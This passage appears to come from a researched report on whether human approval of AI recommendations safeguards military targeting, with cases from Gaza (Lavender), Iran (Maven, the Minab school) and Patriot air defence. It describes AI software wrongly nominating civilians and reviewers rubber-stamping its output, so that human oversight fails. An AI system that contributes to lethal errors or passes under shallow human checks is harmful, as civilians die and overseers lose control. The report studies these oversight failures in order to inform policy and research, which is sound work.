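The percentages are only roughly comparable. The radiologists' figures include mistakes they would have made anyway. The figures for the public and the cadets probably understate how often people failed to catch the machine's errors, because they count only people who changed their answer. Cadets received AI advice in about 520 of the easier rounds, and the published tally covers 516, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who had already made the same mistake as the machine would then be counted as having resisted it.

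Even so, definitions alone can't explain a range as wide as 8 to 79. There are experiments to support both people who regard human approval as the decisive safeguard and people who think it changes little. The dermatologists, the cadets and the public had all committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. They also had a fairly self-contained question to answer, while Skitka's students had to stop steering to check a gauge.

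### When a reviewer knows less than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to an approval step. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

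People and AI together beat either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for two tasks, the AI alone identified 73% of fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. For photographs of birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the machine.

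For targeting, this means that a reviewer is most useful when she knows something the software does not, such as that a suspicious convoy belongs to a wedding. She adds little if she has only the same blurred image and less practice at reading it. But accuracy counts missing a fighter and wrongly nominating a civilian as equal mistakes, which they are not under a law that protects civilians. If software assessing 100 fighters and 100 civilians is wrong about ten of each, it makes 20 mistakes. A reviewer who keeps eight of the ten wrongly nominated civilians off the list but also rejects 20 of the 90 correctly nominated fighters makes the system less accurate, because the total rises to 32.

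Improving the software can make the human reviewer less effective. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the system and handle rare emergencies. Monitoring is exhausting, and operators who no longer do the ordinary work lose the practice they would need in an emergency, so they need more training than before the automation. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

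In the model, better software can lead to more wrongful approvals if reviewers trust it more, which weakens the case for waiting until the software improves. Suppose engineers halve the false positive rate to 0.5%, cutting false nominations from 99 to about 50. If reviewers come to trust the improved software and their catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, they wrongly approve about 25 people, about five more than before.

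Using the system may also change the reviewer's own judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments on classifying images with a biased AI. Participants kept making the AI's errors after the researchers had taken it away. An analyst who has spent a year with a flawed target list may therefore be a poor choice to audit it.

### What researchers have tried as a remedy

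As a precaution, people can decide before they see the machine's output. This preserves an independent judgement and records how often the machine changed someone's mind. Even so, the dermatologists gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model disagreed with them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, so the trial gives no strong reason to insist on either order. In targeting, deciding first would also require an analyst to study each person without the software's assessment, which is the work the army bought the software to avoid.

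The evidence on explanations is mostly disappointing. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected performance. Jabbour and colleagues, whose study *AI Consilium* also cites, found that systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove this harm. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased output sharply reduced the benefit that less experienced doctors got from a language model, and adding the model's chain of reasoning did not restore it.

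Results from Chanda and colleagues suggest that the evidence a model cites can either help a reviewer catch an error or persuade the reviewer to accept it. When the model was wrong and the doctor judged that none of its citations supported its answer, the doctor kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support the wrong answer, the doctor kept the correct one in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may account for part of the gap. The same could happen with a target. A map of a man's phone calls to known fighters seems to support the claim that he is one of them, but the map would look the same if he were their landlord.

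Information about reliability seems more promising, at least when specific. The students in Skitka's study used it well when it appeared next to the conflicting readings, and the West Point cadets paid attention to how thoroughly the system had been tested. A statement such as "in this area, half of the nominations above this score were wrong" gives a reviewer a reason to look harder, though someone would first have to establish that it is true.

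Skitka tested whether a second reviewer helps, using another 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. The pairs did no better on either kind of error. Each co-pilot also had to solve arithmetic problems, as a stand-in for a real co-pilot's other duties, so a second person with nothing else to do might have helped more. But two people at the same screen are not independent, because each can assume that the other has checked. If they were independent and each caught 80% of errors, together they would catch 96% and wrongly approve only four of the 99. A rule that two people must confirm a biometric match therefore does more if neither knows the other's verdict.

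The second reviewer could also be an AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, had a language model check financial summaries that another AI had drafted, some with one planted error. With a single lookup in the original documents, the model caught about a third of the errors. More lookups helped, but each added less than the last. For targeting, it matters at least as much whether an AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the software it reviews, and an experiment on financial summaries cannot settle that.

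Skitka used the same 144 students to test instructions and training. Adding the word "verify" to every prompt had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify every prompt. Students who learned about automation bias itself, and how to avoid it, followed an average of 2.6 of six false prompts, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. They still missed as many unannounced events as the others, probably because nothing reminded them to check when there was no prompt.

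A supervisor can also seed the queue with known false cases and count how many the reviewers reject. *EduPanel* used planted errors in this way to measure the catch rate, but did not test whether reviewers become more careful when they expect them. They might, because seeding makes errors more frequent and weakens the impression that the machine is always right. Even if they don't, seeding gives a useful, though not very precise, estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers reject 22 of 50 seeded cases, the estimate is 44%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 58%. An army would also need a reliable way to keep any seeded case that reviewers approve from reaching a weapon.

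The remedy people most often ask for is more time. It is necessary, since nobody can check 30 tracks in a minute, but experiments suggest that it is not sufficient. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while right advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues studied people planning missile strikes. Under time pressure, participants used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

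How people use the time may depend on how much effort checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. Many approval screens also make correction harder than approval. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. The approval times of seconds that journalists reported from Gaza would be alarming on any of this evidence, but an hour is not much better if the reviewer has no other source to consult.

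### Rejecting sound advice

Reviewers also overrule machines that are right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. The dermatologists whose first answer was wrong rejected the model's correct answer about 36% of the time. In a 1999 experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of college students chose to ignore an aid whose answer they saw only after giving their own. Having people answer first may protect them from bad advice partly because it makes them less willing to take any advice.

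Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds counted, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. If it includes rounds in which a person already agreed with the machine, people who had nothing to change were counted as rejecting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence rather than distrust. It still seems safe to conclude that the cadets' training did not make them better at accepting correct advice, because the two groups' figures were almost identical.

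The type of decision matters as well. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and some who agreed with its advice refused to give it any credit. People who distrust a machine's judgment on whether an attack is right may still accept its claim about who is in the building, even though whether the attack is right can depend on who is there.

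A reviewer's aversion to the machine's advice protects civilians when the machine recommends an attack, but endangers them when it recommends against one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If the targets are incoming missiles, wrongly rejecting a nomination can also lead to the deaths of the people the system was defending.

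### From the laboratory to operations

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were cadets who looked at pictures of aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Applying a catch rate from this literature to a targeting cell is a large extrapolation.

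Operational reviewers may do better than participants in experiments because they have training, colleagues and lawyers to consult, and sometimes hours to find another source. They also know that a mistake may kill someone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that experimental tasks and procedures may not resemble those used in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research more broadly for consisting largely of artificial checking tasks and abstract argument, with little connection to how people actually oversee AI.

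Other differences may make errors harder for analysts to catch than for people in the experiments. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where the picture was clear enough to check the advice. A targeting analyst has no such gauge, and the drone footage may be too poor to show what a man is carrying. The intelligence report that seems to confirm the software's result may come from the same phone data the software used. Experiments also last minutes or hours, while analysts may work with one system for months, which gives boredom and habit more time to develop.

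The reviewer's organisation may influence her decisions more than her own psychology does. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems to show how policies and procedures can produce automation bias. If a commander expects a certain number of targets per day, an analyst has to explain herself when she rejects half of the nominations but not when she approves them all. None of the students, doctors or cadets in these experiments faced that pressure.

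Experimenters also know which advice was wrong, because they planted it. An army that bombs a house often cannot establish afterwards who was inside. If it records the dead as fighters because the software had nominated them, it counts any mistaken approval as correct, and the reviewer's measured catch rate is higher than her real one.

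## What happened when machines recommended targets and people approved them?

Two militaries have used AI decision support for attacks on a large scale: Israel's in Gaza from October 2023, and the United States' in its war with Iran in 2026. People approved the attacks in both wars, but neither military has published records of how those people decided. Most of the evidence is therefore what officers and officials told journalists, usually anonymously.

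### Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, describes Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected fighters, and "Where's Daddy?", which sends an alert when they come home. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generates targets. A November 2023 report in +972 described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which finds buildings. The table combines the officers' accounts with the military's description of the Gospel.

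| | Gospel | Lavender | "Where's Daddy?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Intelligence about buildings and facilities | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents | The location of people already marked |
| Output | A recommended building | A score for each person, and a list of suspects | An alert that someone has entered his home |
| Who approved | An analyst, who was supposed to reach the same identification | An intelligence officer | Officers, who chose whom to track and authorised the strike |
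| What came next | An air strike on the building | Tracking, then usually a strike on the suspect's home | A strike on the house, sometimes hours later |

The Israeli military said on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and gives an analyst a recommendation. The aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. According to The Conversation's summary of the +972 report, the system generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new technology had produced 100 in a day.

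A complete match is a strong check only if the analyst identifies the building from separate evidence. The military's description doesn't make clear whether analysts did this.

Lavender's engineers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they had in common, such as belonging to a chat group with a known fighter or changing phones often. It then scored residents from 1 to 100, and the army decided how high a score made someone a suspect. The officers told +972 Magazine that the system had identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and marked them and their homes for possible air strikes.

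Some of its mistakes followed directly from this method. The officers said it sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, and people who shared a fighter's name or used a fighter's old phone. One source objected that the training examples included civil defence workers. If so, the software marked more of them because its engineers had given it the wrong target profile, rather than because it malfunctioned.

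"Where's Daddy?" has the simpler job of reporting when a suspect enters his house, but a strike can go wrong even when the alert is correct. For example, the system might correctly report that a man came home at nine in the evening. If he leaves at eleven and nobody checks again before an aircraft attacks at one in the morning, the strike kills his family but not him. The officers described cases like this. They also said the army preferred to attack suspects at home because they were easier to find there.

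### Twenty seconds per target

According to the officers, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred of the people on the list by hand and found about 90% of the identifications correct. After that, officers did not have to examine why Lavender had listed someone or the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that he was male.

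If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This estimate is rough. If the checkers found 30 errors in a sample of 300, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 14%. The rate would rise if the army later lowered the score that made someone a suspect, and it also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. Being on the list did not automatically lead to a strike, so the estimate doesn't show how many of the 3,700 the army attacked.

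At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Spending ten minutes on each name would take the same officer about three years.

The officer used that time to check whether the target was a man, which matters even more than how long the check took. As far as the army knew, the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Suppose a fighter sells his phone and Lavender goes on treating its user as the fighter. The officer rejects the target if he hears that the new user is a woman, but approves it if the new user is a man. The check therefore caught almost none of the men whom the software had wrongly marked, however long or carefully the officer listened.

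Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian, which published the Israeli military's reply. The military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

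The two accounts directly contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a fighter. They conflict less on approval, because the military described what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. An army can require its officers to examine targets independently, and the officers can treat 20 seconds as enough. First-hand testimony from six officers is good evidence that such approvals took place, but weaker evidence of how common they were, because six officers cannot have seen every unit, and those who talk to journalists may be the ones the practice troubled most.

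Much of the harm the officers described would have happened even if the software had made no errors. They said the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior Hamas member, and as many as 100 for a commander. A reviewer who applies such a rule correctly approves the strike, and the deaths of the fighter's neighbours do not lower the share of errors she catches.

### Maven

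The main American system began in 2017 as Project Maven. Intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video, and Maven's engineers wanted software to search the video and alert the analysts when something of interest appeared. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a US House committee that good image recognition had not been enough, because analysts were still moving between eight unconnected screens and many PowerPoint slides.

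Palantir's current Maven Smart System combines data and planning in one program. Users can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this condenses hours or days of work into minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon had relied on Maven in Iran to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons. On this description, Maven is a decision support system that covers much of the targeting cycle, from finding a target to matching it with a weapon.

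On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, an official programme with its own lasting budget. In his memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, Feinberg cited the need for "stable funding" and for integration across the department. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the change was due by the end of the fiscal year in September and that the Army would manage the contracts. It also reported that the new status was supposed to enable rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for the system's performance. The military was already using Maven in a major war when its leadership presented rigorous testing standards as a future benefit, though it may well have tested the system before.

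Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon about permitted uses. Reports differ on what Claude does. The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Air Force Times reported that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

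If the second account is right, the draft justification deserves as much attention as the ranking. A lawyer who receives a finished argument that a strike is lawful has to find the flaw in it rather than work through the question from the start, and the argument may leave out whatever would have raised a doubt. The dermatologists were in a similar position when they mostly accepted a wrong answer that a citation seemed to support.

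### Speed and scale in the war with Iran

Stanley told the committee in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. According to Just Security, more than 1,000 targets were selected in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as the military could process before it had Maven.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent on each target depends on how many people reviewed them and when. Fifty teams working round the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and ten teams about 14 minutes. Planners could also have examined many of the fixed sites months before. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers or the timing of their reviews.

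Stanley's figures do not show which part of targeting now takes seconds. In his statement, he says the software shortened targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and a page later that it reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East "from weeks to hours". The two figures may refer to different steps. It would be unremarkable to fetch a satellite image in seconds, but alarming to decide that quickly whether to bomb what it shows.

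He also says in the statement that advanced AI searches large datasets faster than an analyst alone and often more accurately, but he gives no number. A 2024 comparison, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at about 60% and that of human analysts at 84%. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so it would be wrong to apply the 60% to the war with Iran. But the Pentagon has not released a newer comparison, and "often" could describe a system that is better than analysts at finding ships and worse at telling a barracks from a school.

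### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war, and most of the dead were children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

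The best-supported cause is outdated information about the site. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry held the United States responsible and that the military may have relied on such information. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry pointed to the American military, and the Post described the probable cause as an intelligence error on the target list. The military had believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that the site had since gained walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor points out that reviewers who did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

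Later reports suggest that other people in the military had reason to doubt it. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, writes that the military also missed a note that identified the site as a school. These accounts are compatible with Semafor's, because an organisation can hold the right information in one database while the person who approves the target looks at another.

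AI's role is much less certain. The inquiry examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that, according to the internal findings, the technology had not caused the misidentification, and Semafor's sources likewise blamed people. In September, however, Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the officials named overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's headline goes further than the officials, who listed AI as one of several causes.

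David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US forces in the Middle East, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that explains little about what went wrong. People could have left an old entry in a database, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and a person could then have approved it. Both "human error" and "overreliance on AI" would then accurately describe the strike.

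The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that if the military fed the system outdated data, it configured the system badly, because such platforms can flag the age of their data and prompt someone to look at newer images. This is a reasonable argument about what the software could have done, but it is conditional, and nobody outside the inquiry knows which settings the planners used or whether the system displayed a warning that someone dismissed.

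To show that AI made the difference, investigators would need to establish what would have happened without it. Analysts with hours to spend on the site might have opened a recent image and seen a playground, or they might have trusted the same database entry, as analysts did long before anyone used AI. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, received independent findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by 23 October 2026.

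A reviewer who only compared Maven's recommendation with the database it came from would have found that the two agreed, so more time would not have helped.

### The claim that decision support reduces civilian harm

Supporters of these systems have a serious argument that software could catch errors like the one at Minab, where people overlooked an old label on one site among thousands. It could compare every entry on a target list with recent satellite images, public maps and lists of protected places, and repeat the check on the morning of the attack. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for this, and that an automatic comparison with a service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) describes how Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures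 and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such checks can work only if the checking software does not rely on the same database as the targeting software.

The argument also concerns collateral damage estimates, the forecasts of civilian harm that planners make before a strike. These depend on the weapon, the building's construction, the angle of attack, and how many people are likely to be nearby at that hour. A planner in a hurry may work through two or three combinations, while software can calculate hundreds and might find that a smaller bomb at night would destroy a warehouse without hitting the market beside it.

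The calculation depends on an accurate count of people, though. Abraham's sources described an Israeli program that estimated how many civilians were in a house from the number who lived there before the war and the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If ten people used to live in a house and half the neighbourhood had gone, the program counted five. If the family had in fact stayed and taken in eight relatives, there would be 18 people in the house, but the planner would still see a count of five. The sources said that in earlier operations the army had watched houses to find out who was inside.

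Software is also more consistent than tired people, because it applies the same rule to the first and last targets of a shift. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command, favours AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can, Task & Purpose reports. In the same article, David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and AI that controls it. But consistency helps only if the rule is sound. A program that treats the owner of a second-hand phone as a fighter makes that mistake wherever the army runs it, not just on one shift as a careless analyst would.

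There is little evidence that any of this has reduced harm in practice. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven did not necessarily cause the rise in deaths, because a military that fights harder, or under looser rules, will kill more civilians whatever software it uses. In the case of Iran, the rules had changed. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme, begun in 2022, to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack. Allam also reports that the administration lowered the level of authorisation for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly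 have reduced civilian harm.

Software could reduce the civilian deaths from each strike and still increase the total. Suppose it halves the expected civilian deaths per strike from two to one, but also lets an army carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100. The total rises from 200 to 1,000. But if the army would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, at the earlier rate of two deaths per strike, the software would have saved 1,000 lives. The right comparison depends on whether the number of strikes was limited by what commanders wanted or by how many targets their staff could find. In Gaza, the staff's capacity to find targets seems to have mattered. According to Progressive Hub, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit wrote under a pseudonym in 2021 of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and recommended using AI to remove it.

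### The Washington hearing and the missing records

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, KTVZ reports. But on 16 September, witnesses before Congress warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

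The occasion was apparently the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which a Democrat and a Republican from the House of Representatives hosted. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and the commission put Abraham's report on Lavender into the record. Nobody on the panel represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so although the hearing could test the argument that approval is a safeguard, it could not establish how Maven's users had reviewed their targets.

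Rosen and Anderson-Samways had made a similar case in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo. They reject the presumption that a system preserves human judgement merely because it shapes the use of force without carrying it out, and point out that people under time pressure find its recommendations hard to verify independently. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks militaries to keep the speed and scale of such systems within what their users can mentally handle. A military could, for instance, limit the number of nominations per reviewer per shift, although the right limit would depend on what each check involves.

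The members of Congress who oversee the military knew little more than the public. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that the leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, though Rob Wittman, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, was confident that a human was in the loop.

The testimony from Gaza and the figures from Iran are good evidence that software let both militaries nominate targets much faster, as the officers' accounts are that some of the review was very shallow. This evidence doesn't show how many errors the software caused. To find out, investigators would need a record of each decision showing what the system recommended and with what score, how old its data was, what else the reviewer opened and for how long, whether the reviewer rejected the recommendation, and what people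 later found at the site. They would also need the rejected nominations, because a list of bombed targets leaves out the errors that reviewers caught.

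## What happened when machines selected and fired?

Air defence provides the best-documented cases of automatic fire. Armies and navies have used it for decades and have investigated some of its worst mistakes. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, 89 states operate such systems. Most of these systems, like the Patriot, have both a manual mode and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operator intervenes.

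### The Patriot's two modes

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a US Army system of the early 1970s meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). He considers automatic fire reasonable for Safeguard, because people would have accepted a very high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one kind of aircraft or missile for another, and its automatic mode gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement.

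When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots first engaged Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. After the war, the Army was confident in automatic fire, and it then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

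### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when the software of an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry. They fired, killing both airmen.

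A person approved this shot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that the battery was in the mode that requires approval and that the operator accepted the software's identification.

The British inquiry found that several other safeguards had failed first. The software's target profile for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world and was so broad that a jet coming in to land could match it. The board thought the profile should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the encrypted query, had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so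 the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated, not that it fired automatically.

The operator's approval added little protection because almost everything the operator knew came from the same radar track and unanswered query that the system relied on. More time would probably have helped here, unlike at Minab. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

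### The American F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could fire until someone switched its launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the rush. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White,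 was killed.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. In this account people wrongly decided to fire, whereas Hawley's implies that nobody decided to fire. His team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, which makes his explanation of the launchers credible, but the public summary doesn't settle which account is right.

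According to Central Command, the operators became more confident because the two batteries agreed. That agreement would have been good evidence if the batteries' errors had been independent, but the batteries used the same kind of radar and the same software, so one source of interference could have misled both.

The investigators also disagreed about blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

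### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

American Patriot units engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) calculates that 18% of these 11 engagements were against their own side. But the system did well at its main job. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life.

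The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot batteries deployed, batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that volume, even a tiny error rate leads to accidents. If there were two million observations, for example, one wrong engagement per million would produce both losses.

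The Army had trained its crews for a heavy missile attack, in which most fast objects are hostile and a delay is fatal, but almost everything in the sky above them was friendly. Hawley found that their training did not cover the software's misclassification of some objects, even though tests had revealed it before the war.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley supports better training and more sceptical crews, but doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that is nearly always right. The general who asked for his help described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a Patriot with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whichever mode it is in.

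After the second loss, the US Air Force's immediate remedy was to bar the batteries from firing without its specific permission. They shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for permission. It was luck that Iraq fired no more of them at areas the Patriots were defending.

CNAS draws a more favourable lesson about human control, because although people failed to prevent either loss, they could stop the system afterwards. A software flaw is present in every battery that runs the software, whereas thousands of people are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could well have occurred again. Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. CNAS argues that a Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept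 shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. The Patriot's automatic mode does let the crew intervene, so this is an extreme case, but it supports a cap on the number of engagements.

### The USS Vincennes

In the Tornado's case, people accepted the machine's incorrect output. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread accurate data, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter, and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

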